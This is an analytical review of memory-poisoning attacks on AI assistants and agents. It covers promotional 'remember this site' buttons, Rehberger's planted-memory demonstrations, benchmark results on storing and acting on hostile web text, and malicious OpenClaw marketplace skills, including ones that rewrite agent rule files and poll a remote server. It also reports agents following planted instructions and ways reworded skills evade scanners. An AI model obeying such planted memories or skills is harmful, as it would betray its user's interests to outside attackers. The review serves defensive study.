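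Sources disagree on whether visitors can stop the request before it runs. Microsoft says it runs automatically after the click, and its screenshots show the assistant already answering. Search Engine Land's *AI buttons*, by the search consultant Casey Markee, says users can edit or ignore the text before running it. Both descriptions may be correct for different assistants. Where the request runs at once, a visitor can read it beforehand only by hovering over the link and deciphering a long web address.

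### Rehberger's demonstrations in 2024 and 2025

The security researcher Johann Rehberger had already shown that strangers could write to an assistant's memory. In 2024 he got ChatGPT to save false facts about a user, such as an age of 102, from images, documents and web pages that the user had asked it to look at. OpenAI initially treated this as a safety issue, not a security vulnerability. That September he published a more serious attack, in which a planted memory made the ChatGPT app for Mac send the user's later conversations to his server. OpenAI blocked the route the data took out of the app, but Rehberger said that untrusted content could still create memories.

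In February 2025, the security researcher Johann Rehberger planted false memories in Google's Gemini through a document that a user asked it to summarise. The document's hidden instructions took effect only after the user replied with an ordinary word such as "yes", so Gemini treated the user as having approved the change. Google rated the risk low because the user had to open a malicious document and then respond, and because it thought a false memory could do little damage. Gemini also displayed a notice when it saved a memory.

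### What Microsoft counted

Microsoft's researchers examined links to AI assistants that appeared in email traffic over 60 days. They found 50 distinct prompts meant to influence an assistant's memory for promotional purposes, although the report's opening says "over 50". The prompts came from 31 companies in more than a dozen industries, including finance, health, legal services and software. Some coverage mixes up the two numbers, such as the AI-generated summary in OECD's *Microsoft Warns of Widespread AI Recommendation Poisoning Attacks*, which gives the number of companies as more than 50.

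All the companies were real businesses, and one sold security products. Most of the prompts Microsoft published were instructions to remember a website as an authority on some subject. The most aggressive also included advertising copy that listed a product's features. Several promoted health or financial sites, where bad advice can be harmful, and one promoted a web address that people could easily confuse with a well-known one. Microsoft also warns that an assistant that trusts a site may trust comments strangers post there.

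The count is a poor measure of the practice's scale. It covers distinct prompts, so a prompt found in a million emails counts the same as one found in a single email. The sample includes a button on a web page only if somebody emailed its link. The 31 companies are therefore a minimum, and the number of people who clicked is unknown. An attempt harms nobody if the assistant doesn't store the note, but the OECD summary treats the harm as having already happened because Microsoft had tracked actual attempts.

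### Why companies do it

Marketers discussed the technique openly months before Microsoft's report. Yesilyurt (2025) introduced it as CiteMET in *Why "AI Share Buttons" Might Be the Smartest Growth Hack* and called it "SEO for AI memory", a reference to search engine optimisation, the practice of adapting a website so that it ranks higher in search results. He was losing visitors from Google and wanted another source of traffic. He suggested, for instance, that a shop could run a campaign before Black Friday so that its customers' assistants would already have the brand in memory when the customers asked what to buy.

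He also released a free link generator and a free plugin for WordPress, a common system for running websites. Berry's *CiteMET grows your LLM traffic with AI share URL buttons* promotes a free programming library that generates the links. Microsoft thinks such tools explain how quickly the practice spread, because a company only needs to install a plugin.

A recommendation from an assistant can be worth money. Iannelli and Ai (2026), in *From Prompt to Purchase*, studied people who had shown no recent interest in a brand before an assistant recommended it. The share who then searched Google for the brand was 4.3 percentage points above a matched baseline, and the share who visited its website was 2.4 points above. Iannelli and Ai work for Scrunch AI, which has a commercial interest in the subject. Their result may not apply to people who click a summary button, who have just been on the company's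 website.

#### The marketers' defence

Yesilyurt answers the charge of gaming the system with "yes… and no". He argues that every website in a search index already feeds language models, and that a button merely lets a site's owner guide how the models encounter its content. According to de Wet's *Microsoft found an LLM attack in the wild* (2026), he said after Microsoft's report that the word "remember" was never intended to be coercive. Berry emphasises that the reader starts the exchange and gets a useful summary from it. He advises against requests that tell an assistant to ignore its earlier instructions.

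Markee condemns hidden instructions as deception but compares a visible request to a bookmark, which the user is free to save or not. He also points out that a personal memory doesn't retrain the model or change anyone else's answers. This is an important difference from the shared memory banks that MINJA attacked, although a popular website can still offer its button to millions of people.

Markee also has evidence that readers find such buttons useful. Readers of Leite's Culinaria, a food blog, clicked them 5,416 times for ingredient substitutions, 1,640 times to change the number of portions, 1,531 times to adapt a recipe to a diet and 745 times for a summary. But none of these functions requires the assistant to remember the website, so their popularity does not justify adding a request to do so.

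The blog also received 1,835 visits from ChatGPT between November 2025 and March 2026, up from 232 in the same months a year earlier. There was no comparison with a similar site without buttons, so some or all of the increase may have come from ChatGPT's general growth.

### How often does it work?

A simple calculation shows what one would have to measure. Suppose N people click a button, and the assistant stores the note for a share s of them. Those people later ask an average of q questions on the subject, and the note raises the probability that an answer recommends the company by d. Then

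extra recommendations = N × s × q × d

With invented values of 10,000 clicks, s = 0.3, q = 2 and d = 0.1, the company gains 600 recommendations. If the developer improves the assistant's filters so that s falls to 0.01, the company gains 20. Microsoft reports none of these four quantities, though it says that success varied between assistants and over time.

Measuring s and d would require an experiment. Researchers could create two groups of accounts and give both a button that asks for a summary, but have the button also ask the assistant to remember the company in only one group. They would then check what each assistant had stored and ask the same shopping questions in new conversations over several weeks. The group without the added request is necessary because an assistant may retain something from even a plain summary. Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, cites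 an investigation by Rehberger indicating that ChatGPT puts a detailed summary of past chats into its system prompt. ChatGPT can show some of the memories behind an answer, but OpenAI cautions that the list may be incomplete.

The researchers would also have to ask each question many times, because an assistant that names a company once after someone clicks the company's button might have named it anyway. And they would have to ask through the app that consumers use. Uberti-Bona Marin, Bertaglia and colleagues (2026), in *If I Had to Buy Just ONE*, examined 1,536 answers to product questions from ChatGPT, Gemini and Google Search. They conclude that researchers can't assume a single answer represents the advice consumers get, or that answers obtained through an API, the interface for programmers, do.

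Search Engine Journal describes an informal test from before Microsoft's report. Its writer asked ChatGPT questions from an account whose memory did not contain the website, and the site did not appear as a source. This fits Markee's point that only the person who clicks is affected, but it doesn't show whether that person is affected.

A planted instruction can hurt the brand it promotes. *The Injection Paradox* (2026) tested seven models on recommendations for wireless earbuds, giving each model 40 retrieved documents, one of which contained an instruction to favour a particular brand. The instruction raised recommendations of that brand by 23 percentage points in GPT models but lowered them by 18 points in Claude Sonnet and 46 in Claude Opus. A model can recognise a retrieved document as outside material, but a stored memory looks like the user's own preference, so the models might react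 differently to it. Laboratory studies that plant memories through web pages are a closer comparison to companies' planting of memories.

The companies in Microsoft's report meet the first two conditions for de facto control because they chose the text and the assistants' developers did not decide whether each note entered memory. Whether they meet the third depends on s and d. If an assistant stored the note and later followed it, the company controlled part of one person's assistant until that person found and deleted the note.

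### When persuasion becomes tampering

Microsoft compares the practice to adware, software that stays on someone's computer and keeps showing advertisements, while marketers compare it to search optimisation. Ordinary search optimisation changes what a company publishes about itself. A search engine can treat the page as the company's own claim and weigh it against rival pages, and outsiders can see where it ranks. But a claim that arrives through a button looks like the user's own view, so the assistant has less reason to discount it as advertising. The resulting note is also stored in a private account, where competitors and consumer groups can't see it.

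Markee's comparison with bookmarks works for the "Remember this site" button he lists. It works less well for another button he recommends, on a recipe for cod, which asks the assistant to summarize the page and to associate the website with expertise in quick seafood dinners. A bookmark helps its owner find a page again, but it does not present the site as an expert source when the owner later asks for the best fish recipe.

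He considers the example transparent because the whole request appears in the assistant. Search Engine Journal is stricter and accepts the buttons as a nudge only "if there's proper disclosure about what clicking the button does". The stricter standard is better because the request may already have run before the user has had time to read it. It also applies whether or not the company deserves trust. Even an excellent cookery site tampers with a visitor's assistant if its button promises a summary but also changes later advice without telling the visitor. If the label explains the change and the visitor still clicks, the site has used persuasion instead.

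Search engine companies already prohibit some forms of manipulation. In July 2024, Microsoft's Bing prohibited web pages from attempting prompt injection on the models it uses, with removal from its results as the heaviest penalty (Search Engine Roundtable, *Prompt Injection Added To Bing Webmaster Guidelines*, 2024). Google clarified on 15 May 2026 that its existing spam rules cover attempts to manipulate AI-generated answers in its search engine (PPC Land, 2026). Because those rules concern Google's own search engine, they might cover a button that opens Google's AI Mode but do not obviously cover one that writes to ChatGPT's memory.

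The assistants' developers can intervene more directly. Microsoft says that Copilot filters known injection patterns, separates users' instructions from outside content and lets users inspect the assistant's saved memories. The company could no longer reproduce several previously reported attacks. Separating instructions from outside content helps against these buttons only if Copilot treats a request from a link as outside content, even though it appears in the user's input box.

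Search penalties could still deter companies. Yesilyurt concedes that his method depends on search traffic, because people have to find a page before they can click its button.

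## Web content that stays in an agent's memory

The "Summarize with AI" buttons put a company's request into the visitor's own message. The author of an ordinary web page, email or document has no such disguise and, unlike the fellow users who plant records in a shared memory, never talks to the agent. The agent reads her text as outside material during some other task. To influence later sessions, the text has to clear three hurdles:

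1. The agent or its software has to store the text, or something with the same meaning.
2. The stored entry has to survive later updates, which may cut, merge or summarise it.
3. The software has to retrieve it for a task where it can make a difference.

The model may still ignore text that clears all three, so the experiments also measure whether the agent acted on it.

### Getting stored

Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, a paper from an ICML workshop, distinguish four channels through which agents write to long-term memory:

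- **Explicit instruction.** Some text tells the agent to remember something, and the agent stores what the text specifies.
- **Standing policy.** The system prompt tells the agent to save, for instance, anything relevant, and the model judges what qualifies.
- **Compaction.** When the context window fills up or the session ends, the model summarises what has happened and the software saves the summary.
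- **Experience to procedure.** The agent turns a finished task into a reusable skill.

Only the first channel requires an instruction. In the other three, the model selects what to store, so text on a page can be stored just because it looks useful. Dash and colleagues described six classes of attack on these channels and tested them with MPBench, a set of 3,240 cases in which an agent encounters planted text while handling files, email, web pages and similar material. They ran it on OpenClaw and on HERMES, an agent that can also write its own skills. Both agents used GPT-OSS-120B.

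| Attack class | How the text gets in | Stored by OpenClaw | Stored by HERMES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit command | It tells the agent to remember something | 18.25% | 42.67% |
| Conditional command | It takes effect after a reply the user is likely to give anyway | 67.89% | 76.00% |
| Salience-driven compaction | It repeats a claim until the summary treats it as important | 45.10% | 85.17% |
| Policy-conformant fact | It states a falsehood that looks like the information the agent should keep | 8.33% | 64.50% |
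| False precedent | It imitates the record of an earlier task that went well | 31.67% | 73.33% |
| Skill procedure | It adds a hostile step to a task that the agent then saves as a skill | Not applicable | 58.33% |

Rehberger used the conditional command against Gemini. A later section covers the skill attack, along with other ways of turning planted experience into skills.

HERMES stored planted text in 66.67% of cases on average and OpenClaw in 34.25%. The gap is widest for false facts, which contain no command. Dash and colleagues attribute the gap to HERMES's permissive policy on what to save and its low compaction threshold of 2,200 characters. HERMES also stored repeated claims twice as often as it followed a plain command to remember something, so training it to ignore such commands would not stop repeated claims, the most successful attack.

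#### False memories about the user

Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Memory*, tried to make assistants store invented facts about their users, such as a preference for a brand, a large debt or a wish to have certain files handled a particular way. They call this sleeper memory poisoning, because the false memory may do nothing until a later conversation touches on its subject. Each of their 700 test cases paired a document, such as a court ruling, a news article or a piece of code, with a false memory. The memory was meant to change what the assistant said in 500 cases and what an agent did with its tools in the other 200. Language models had refined one reusable piece of planted text over many rounds on separate material.

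When the assistant managed its own memory, GPT-5.5 stored 99.8% of the planted memories meant to change its answers, compared with 95.0% for Kimi K2.6, 88.6% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 64.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Memories meant to change the assistant's actions were harder to plant. GPT-5.5 still stored 91.5% of them, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 stored only 6.5%.

These differences come partly from the setup around each model. When Pulipaka and colleagues ran GPT-5.5 in a setup modelled on Claude's or Gemini's, it stored far fewer false memories. The setups differed in how they presented documents, where they placed memories and how they described the memory tool. Claude stayed comparatively resistant to the action memories even in more permissive setups, which suggests that its training also helps.

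The researchers also tried 25 attacks on each of three live websites. ChatGPT and Claude each stored the false memory in 24 cases, and Kimi did in 22. However, the researchers had picked these attacks from those that had already succeeded in the laboratory. The result confirms that the laboratory setups resembled the real products, but it doesn't mean that 96% of such attacks on Claude would work.

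#### Coding agents' instruction files

Coding agents seem harder to influence this way. Gadgil, Alexander and colleagues (2026) studied Claude Code and Codex, the coding agents of Anthropic and OpenAI, in *Bad Memory*. Both agents store their memory in text files in the user's workspace. In early trials, outside content rarely got either agent to overwrite these files. The researchers suggest that the agents treat the files as more privileged than other text. They report no success rate and say only that such attacks "do not trivially succeed", so a more persistent attacker might succeed more often. For their main experiments, the researchers put the hostile text directly into the files. Hostile text can also enter the files directly in practice, because programmers often copy instruction files that strangers have published.

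In other systems, the model does not decide whether to store something. *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) compared five memory systems whose software processes a record of every finished session. The researchers inserted hostile text into the result of a single tool call. Four of the systems kept some form of it in about 98% of runs. The fifth, Mem0, uses a language model to extract facts from the session, and it kept the text in 60.75% of runs.

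#### Screening before storage

An operator can tell the assistant not to form memories from outside content. Pulipaka and colleagues used an automated search to find the best wording for this instruction, which reduced storage of the answer-changing memories to between 0% and 6.2%, depending on the model. When they refined the planted text to get past this defence, storage by Kimi K2.6 rose from 6.2% to 64.6%, while Claude and Gemini still stored nothing. Users could still save memories deliberately with the instruction in place.

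Dash and colleagues tested four prompt-injection detectors. The best one caught 84.44% of attacks with visible signs such as commands or repetition, but only 42.50% of those that looked like ordinary facts or records. A false statement about an office's network policy may be worded exactly like a true one. To reject it, a detector would need access to the real policy or at least to information about where the statement came from.

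### Surviving later updates

In *Zombie Agents*, Yang and colleagues tested whether hostile web text stays in an agent's memory and affects later tasks, using agents that ran on Gemini-2.5-Flash and GLM-4.7-Flash. In the exposure phase, the agent received tasks that led it to a page with hostile text. In the trigger phase, it carried out 20 ordinary tasks unrelated to the page, and the researchers counted how often it also executed the attacker's command. They averaged the results over three runs.

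The two memory designs were a sliding window and a searchable database. With the sliding window, the planted text made the agent write it into memory again before the software cut it. With the database, the text resembled so many kinds of request that the software kept retrieving it.

In the sliding window, ordinary injections disappeared once newer text had filled the space, but the text designed to persist was still there after every later task. In the database, the attack left about 240 copies, compared with about 100 for ordinary injections. When the software retrieved 50 entries for an unrelated request, about 23 were malicious. Three standard defences that mark or repeat parts of the prompt lowered the attack's success rate by only 10 to 15 percentage points.

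The sliding-window agent went through three rounds of baited tasks, while the database agent went through 300, with a database of 3,000 entries. Yang and colleagues conclude that a single exposure can influence later behaviour, but the database experiment doesn't show this. It better represents an agent that checks the same supplier's website every day for most of a year. Evidence for the effect of a single exposure comes from *MemoryDojo*, where the hostile text appeared only once.

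#### What summarising removes

Yang and colleagues also varied what the software did with a session before storing it:

| What the software stored | Later tasks in which the agent executed the command |
|---|---|
| The raw history | About 77% |
| The agent's reflections on the session | About 12% |
| Refined lessons from the session | About 3–15% |

Storing reflections instead of the raw history prevented more than four in five of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. The researchers think that condensing a session into reflections sometimes discards a long injected instruction as noise. They still reject this method as a defence, because 15% of attacks succeeded despite it, which means that an agent can turn a hostile command into a permanent rule of its own.

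How bad the remaining 12% is depends on how the successes are distributed, which an average doesn't reveal. If every task carried an independent 12% risk, an agent would execute the command at least once in 20 tasks with a probability of

1 − 0.88²⁰ ≈ 92%

But perhaps the summary removed the text completely from most agents and left it intact in a few. Then most users would be safe, but a minority would have an agent that obeyed the attacker nearly all the time. Neither outcome is acceptable for an agent that can send a company's files to a stranger, so the researchers are right not to rely on summarising alone. A measure that blocks most attacks is still worth having alongside other defences.

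The larger weakness is that an attacker can write text that survives summarization. The text in *Zombie Agents* was long and full of commands, which made it easy to drop. Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues had a language model rewrite their hostile text to suit each memory system. This raised the share that got through Mem0's fact extraction from 60.75% to 77.42%, and the share of later tasks in which the agent did what the attacker wanted from 7.90% to 21.02%. Pulipaka and colleagues also tested assistants that use a separate program to extract memories from the conversation. That program stored between 54% and 86% of the answer-changing memories for five of the six models, and 13.6% for Claude.

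Summarising can even help an attack. The repeated claims in MPBench got into memory through compaction, which picks out whatever seems important. A short, plausible statement that appears several times looks much like something a good summary should include. Stricter summaries would also lose more of the rare but important instructions that Du worries about.

#### When an agent refuses but doesn't delete

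Gadgil and colleagues studied agents that keep their memory in files. No program cuts or summarises old text in these files, so it stays until someone edits it. The researchers built a workspace for a fictional programmer and planted one of three instructions: to make new programs print the user's private login key, to install an outdated software package with known security flaws, or to recommend a particular credit card. The agent then did three tasks. The first and third could bring out the planted behaviour, and the second was unrelated to it. The researchers ran ten trials for each combination of model and instruction.

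| Model | Average attack success over both test tasks | Hostile text still in the files at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 43.3% | 86.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 26.7% | 96.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 15.0% | 50.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 46.7% | 73.3% |

Claude Opus 4.7 usually installed the outdated package but never exposed the key or recommended the card. However, it left the hostile text in place more often than any other model. In one case, it warned the user that the credit card instruction looked like an injection and asked whether to delete it. Asking is reasonable because the file belongs to the user, but until the user answers, a weaker model working in the same folder may read the instruction and follow it.

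GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.2 usually replaced the instruction about the key with a rule against such code. But GPT-5.2 did not recognise the outdated package as a danger. While tidying up, it gave the attacker's text more authority by copying the instruction about the package from a preferences file into the main instruction file, which Codex loads in every session.

Hostile text can also persist outside memory, in the code an agent writes. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote the code that prints the key in 60% of first tasks and in all second tasks. Gadgil and colleagues attribute the increase to the first program, which was by then part of the project and which the agent took as a precedent. Deleting the instruction from the memory file would not have removed that program.

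Each combination had only ten trials, so small differences mean little. Haiku's rate on the first task was 60%, compared with 80% in an earlier batch of the same test, and Opus installed the outdated package in 90% of trials in one batch and 70% in the other. The finding that refusing an instruction and deleting it are separate behaviors is better supported. Opus never followed the instructions about the key and the credit card, but it left the key instruction in place in all ten trials and the credit card instruction in nine.

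#### Copies in later sessions

When an agent follows text that an attacker planted, its memory also stores a record of that session, which may repeat the attacker's instruction in new words. One of the systems tested in *MemoryDojo*, A-MEM, stores sessions as linked notes. When A-MEM retrieved hostile text, the text included these later copies 40% of the time, and 63% of the time after the researchers tailored the attacker's text to A-MEM. An operator who deletes only the original note may therefore not stop the attack.

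The effect usually weakens with time. Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues followed agents for up to 60 sessions as they switched between office work, travel, banking and Slack. In four systems, the agent was less likely to do what the attacker wanted after 30 sessions than in the first ten. In Letta, it kept doing so in about 15% of later tasks. Letta shows the model a core section of memory in every session, so hostile text stored there doesn't have to be selected over other entries.

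### Coming back when it matters

A false memory about a user's debts has no effect when the user asks about recipes. Pulipaka and colleagues therefore placed false memories among genuine ones and started new conversations, half on a related subject and half on an unrelated one. A separate model chose which memories the assistant would see.

| Type of false memory | New request | Memory retrieved | Acted on, if retrieved |
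|---|---|---|---|
| Meant to change answers | Related | 90–95% | 42–85% |
| Meant to change answers | Unrelated | 3–8% | 0–6% |
| Meant to change actions | Related | 94–98% | 60–89% |
| Meant to change actions | Unrelated | 13–18% | 6–17% |

The ranges cover the six models. *Hidden in Memory* gives the 60–89% figure as a share of the cases in which the false memory had reached the model, although the abstract on ICML's website describes it as a share of successful injections.

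Over all three stages, the attack on answers succeeded in 41.0% to 73.9% of related requests and the attack on actions in 3.0% to 66.0%. The 3.0% presumably belongs to Claude Sonnet 4.6, which stored so few of these memories in the first place. For unrelated requests, the rates were at most 1% and 5%. One can't get the combined figures by multiplying the separate ones. For GPT-5.4 and actions, this gives

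0.970 × 0.98 × 0.83 ≈ 79%

which is higher than the combined rate for any model.

An attacker has to guess what the user will ask about later, but this is often easy. A company that plants a preference for its own brand needs that memory only when the user is shopping, which is when the software will retrieve it. An attacker who wants to steal files during any task has to work much harder, as the attackers in *Zombie Agents* did. The victim is also unlikely to notice a relevant false memory, because an answer that uses it can still seem helpful.

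#### Agents that write and retrieve more readily

In MPBench, planted text that had entered memory influenced a related later session in 64.70% of cases on HERMES and 17.40% on OpenClaw. Much of this difference comes from how the two agents retrieve memory. HERMES puts its stored memory into the system prompt at the start of every session, while OpenClaw searches its memory only when the model calls a search tool.

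Since the second rate counts only texts that the agent had stored, multiplying the two rates for each class of attack gives the share that succeeded at both stages. This share averages about 43% for HERMES and 5% for OpenClaw. Dash and colleagues conclude that agents that write and retrieve memory more freely are easier to exploit, and that the settings responsible also help agents with long tasks.

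The mechanism is plausible, but the evidence comes from two agents that differ in many ways. A stronger test would take one agent and change only its rules for saving memories, then only how it retrieves them. MPBench also delivered planted emails, Slack messages and web pages as a labelled block beside the user's request, with a warning that the material was untrusted. A real agent would usually fetch such material with a tool and might get no warning.

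*MemoryDojo* holds the agent constant and changes the memory system, though the systems still differ from one another in several respects. With GPT-5.6 Luna as the model and text that the researchers had not tailored, the results were as follows:

| Memory system | Later tasks in which it retrieved hostile text | Later tasks in which the agent did what the attacker wanted |
|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 89.84% | 21.02% |
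| Memora | 86.18% | 20.38% |
| Letta | 64.88% | 15.30% |
| Mem0 | 56.70% | 7.90% |
| Graphiti | 33.43% | 7.76% |

Graphiti stored the text almost every time but rarely returned it. It keeps a full record of each session but returns only short facts about how people and things are related when searched. In one run, the record contained the attacker's instruction word for word, but the retrieved facts omitted it. Summarising during retrieval can therefore also block an attack, and it keeps the original record available to investigators. Graphiti held up better than the other designs against tailored text, which raised its rate in the last column to only 9.31%, compared with 44.01% for A-MEM and 46.26% for Letta.

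Ordinary use helped protect these agents, much as genuine records protected shared memory banks. Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues repeated the long mixed sequences on agents whose memories already held about 48 ordinary conversations. Letta retrieved hostile text in 7.94% of later tasks, down from 55.66%, and the agent never did what the attacker wanted. With A-MEM and Memora, the agent still did so in about 5% of later tasks. Agents are therefore most exposed in their first weeks of use.

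If text planted on a web page gets into an agent's memory and the agent follows it, the page's author in effect controls the agent. But she can't tell whose agent read the page, or whether the text is still in memory, unless the agent's actions reveal it.

### Why the success rates can't be ranked

The five studies report rates from 3% to almost 100%, but they count different things:

| Study | What counts as a success | Rate |
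|---|---|---|
| *Zombie Agents* | The agent executes the attacker's command during a later, unrelated task | About 77% with raw history, 12% with reflections, 3–15% with refined lessons |
| *Hidden in Memory*, storage | The assistant stores a memory with the intended meaning | 6.5–99.8% when it manages its own memory |
| *Hidden in Memory*, all stages | The assistant stores the memory, retrieves it for a related request and acts on it | 41.0–73.9% for answers, 3.0–66.0% for actions |
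| MPBench, storage | The instruction, or a paraphrase, is in memory after the session | 34.25% on OpenClaw, 66.67% on HERMES |
| MPBench, later influence | The stored instruction influences a related later session | 17.40% on OpenClaw, 64.70% on HERMES |
| *Bad Memory* | The agent follows text that the researchers had put in its files, in a single session | 23.3–63.3%, as averages for each model |
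| *MemoryDojo* | The agent does what the attacker wanted in a later task of the same kind | 7.76–21.02%, or 9.31–46.26% with tailored text |

HERMES's 66.67% counts texts that reached memory, including some that never had any effect, so it isn't directly comparable to the 77% in *Zombie Agents*, which counts commands that an agent executed. *Bad Memory* starts with the text already in memory, so GPT-5.5's average of 60% leaves out the step of getting it there, which outside content rarely managed in the same study.

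The attackers' goals also differed in difficulty, since recommending a hotel is easier to pass off as a user's preference than printing a private key. Some researchers refined their text over many rounds, while others wrote it once. The studies tested models ranging from Gemini-2.5-Flash to GPT-5.6 Luna, but none ran the same attack on both.

The same set of runs can give very different attack success rates, depending on whether you count tasks or runs. In the *MemoryDojo* test with 48 earlier conversations, an agent with Memora did what the attacker wanted in 5.32% of later tasks, but did so at least once in 45.16% of runs. The per-task rate is more useful for estimating total damage, and the per-run rate for deciding whether to give an agent access to a bank account, where one transfer is enough to cause harm.

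## Installed skills: the ClawHub marketplace

Once a user installs a skill, it stays until someone removes it, so its author, unlike the author of a web page, doesn't have to get anything into the agent's memory. In early 2026, attackers uploaded over a thousand malicious skills to ClawHub, the public marketplace for the OpenClaw agent. Most were meant to steal passwords and cryptocurrency. Only a handful of documented skills changed what the agent remembered, recommended or obeyed.

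### What a stranger's skill can do

OpenClaw is the open-source software that ran the agents in Shapira and colleagues' two-week trial. People usually run it on their own computers, so the user is often also the operator. They connect it to email, calendars and messaging apps and let it run commands. Like Anthropic's skills, OpenClaw's are folders with the description and instructions in a SKILL.md file. OpenClaw loads a newly installed skill in the next session, and a single command updates all installed skills to their authors' latest versions.

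Snyk's *Inside the 'clawdhub' Malicious Campaign* explains that a skill inherits whatever permissions the user has granted the agent. If the agent can read the user's email and delete files, a script in the skill can too. OpenClaw tells users to treat other people's skills as untrusted code and to read them before enabling them.

The text of a skill is a separate problem. Schmotz, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues (2026) point out in *Skill-Inject* that a model should ignore commands on a web page but can't simply ignore those in a skill file, which consists entirely of instructions the agent is supposed to follow. The model has to work out which instructions are harmful, and their wording may not show this. An instruction to copy every finished presentation to a backup server could be company policy or theft, depending on who owns the server.

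ClawHub at first let almost anyone publish skills. They only needed an account at least a week old on GitHub, a code-hosting site, according to *ClawHavoc*, a report by Antiy CERT, the emergency response team of a Chinese security company.

### Why the counts differ

The first malicious skills appeared in late January 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Malicious OpenClaw ‘skill’ targets crypto users on ClawHub* reports that OpenSourceMalware counted at least 14 uploaded between 27 and 29 January. Antiy CERT counted 386 more, uploaded by seven attackers on 31 January.

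The security company Koi then audited all 2,857 skills on the marketplace and found 341 malicious ones. Koi's *ClawHavoc* (2026) attributes 335 of them to what appears to be one campaign. These skills posed as cryptocurrency trackers, YouTube tools and the like. Their documentation claimed they needed a helper program, which was malware. On Macs it was Atomic Stealer, which collects passwords, browser data and cryptocurrency wallets.

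Other counts followed:

| Source | Date in 2026 | What it covers | Malicious skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koi | 1 February | All 2,857 skills then on ClawHub | 341 |
| Antiy CERT | 5 February | ClawHub's whole upload history | 1,184 |
| Koi, update | 16 February | Continued scans as ClawHub grew past 10,700 skills | 824 |

Antiy CERT's figure is the highest because it includes skills that ClawHub had already removed, so it can't be used to calculate what share of the marketplace was malicious at any one time. Later accounts often cite it under Koi's name for the campaign. Antiy CERT's count runs to 5 February, and uploads continued in early February, but Tencent's *We Scanned 50,000 Skills* (2026) dates all 1,184 skills to late January. By 2 February, VirusTotal (2026), a malware-scanning service owned by Google, had analysed 314 malicious skills from a single account, hightower6eu. Antiy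 CERT attributes 677 to the same account. That account and one other supplied 90% of Antiy CERT's total, so a few people could have uploaded most of the skills in these counts.

ClawHub had grown much larger by Koi's second count. Koi had found more than twice as many malicious skills, but their share of the marketplace had fallen from about 12% to under 8%.

*ClawdPwned*, a study presented at a workshop of the machine-learning conference ICLR 2026, found far fewer malicious skills. It evaluated 2,556 skills against a standard list of security risks for language-model applications and judged 49, or 1.9%, likely to be malicious. The researchers may have collected their sample before the mass upload or after the removals, or used stricter criteria. The study also reports that 92.4% of malicious skills disclosed sensitive information, but this figure must refer to a different set, because no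 whole number out of 49 gives that percentage.

It is also unclear how many people the attacks harmed. Snyk found a fake version of ClawHub's management tool that had been downloaded 7,743 times. Those downloads didn't necessarily lead to thefts, because the malware ran only if someone carried out the fake installation step. ClawHub removed the fake tool on 3 February, but the attacker returned under a slightly different name the same day.

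### Scanning and what it missed

In February, OpenClaw began checking every published skill with VirusTotal. According to The Hacker News' *Malicious ClawHub Skills* (2026), OpenClaw computes a digital fingerprint of each skill and looks it up in VirusTotal's database. If it finds no match, it uploads the whole skill for analysis, which includes an AI review. ClawHub approves benign skills automatically, shows a warning on suspicious ones, blocks malicious ones and repeats the scan every day, according to IT Digest. OpenClaw said the partnership with VirusTotal was "not a silver bullet". ClawHub also added ClawScan, a review by a language model.

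Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, examined the marketplace between February and May and found five malicious skills that ClawHub had not blocked. Two of them, published on 17 May, offered help with a trading website and used the same fake installation step as the January campaign. ClawHub's audit had passed one of the two. A third hid its malware in a file so large that many scanners skip it. Another security company had disclosed that skill in March, but people could still download it in mid-May. The last two made money from the agents' behaviour. After Unit 42 reported all five, OpenClaw deleted them and banned the accounts. On 1 June, ClawHub announced that NVIDIA would also help screen skills.

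Unit 42 doesn't report how many skills it examined or how many ClawHub had blocked, so the share of malicious skills that got through can't be calculated from its five finds. Saha, Faghih and Feizi (2026), in *Under the Hood of SKILL.md*, measured this share on their own copy of the scanning system. They added a harmful instruction to 47 clean skills, making two versions of each. The scanners flagged all 94, rating 68.2% malicious and the rest suspicious. Under ClawHub's rules, the suspicious ones would have stayed available with a warning. When the researchers rewrote or moved the harmful instructions, between 36.5% and 100% of the skills avoided a block, depending on the method. The method that reached 100% worked because the language model read only the first part of long files, which a marketplace can fix by having it read whole files. Rewording is harder to counter, and 73.9% of the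 reworded skills avoided a block.

Blocking every suspicious skill would stop more attacks but also remove legitimate skills. In a benchmark reviewed in *SkillSecurer* (2026), scanners that look for fixed patterns caught 21–35% of prompt injections and attempts to control the agent, while detectors based on language models caught up to 98%. But in tests by Schmotz and colleagues, language models approved only 88–99% of clean skills. ClawHub had nearly 50,000 skills in April, so at those rates it would wrongly reject roughly 500 to 6,000.

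### Skills that steer the agent

A skill that steals a password harms the user but doesn't change how the agent works. Almost all the skills Koi found were of this kind, and many barely involved the agent because their instructions tricked the user into installing malware. An attacker who takes over the computer could also rewrite the agent's memory, but these campaigns aimed to steal money and credentials.

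Few documented skills steer the agent itself. VirusTotal's *From Automation to Infection (Part II)* (2026) describes two that use the files OpenClaw loads as instructions in every session. The first, devinism, is promoted as the first AI religion and a "benign memetic virus". Its installer writes reminders into SOUL.md, which defines the agent's character, and AGENTS.md, which sets rules for its conduct. Deleting the skill may leave the reminders in place, so its author can keep influencing an agent whose owner believes the skill is gone.

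The second, wake-up, invites agents to join a "collective consciousness". It adds a HEARTBEAT.md file with a standing task that makes the agent contact the author's server every four hours for new instructions. It also tells the agent to recruit others and counts the recruits. *ClawdPwned* lists wake-up-skill, by the same author, as a skill that poisons agents' memory.

Both skills look more like experiments than attacks, and VirusTotal thinks wake-up may be an art project. It does not report how many people installed them or whether they changed any agent's behaviour. VirusTotal, Koi and Unit 42 also describe no skill that planted false facts in MEMORY.md, OpenClaw's file for long-term memories. The public evidence that marketplace skills rewrite agents' identities or memories is therefore thin. VirusTotal shows that the method is possible, but not that criminals use it widely.

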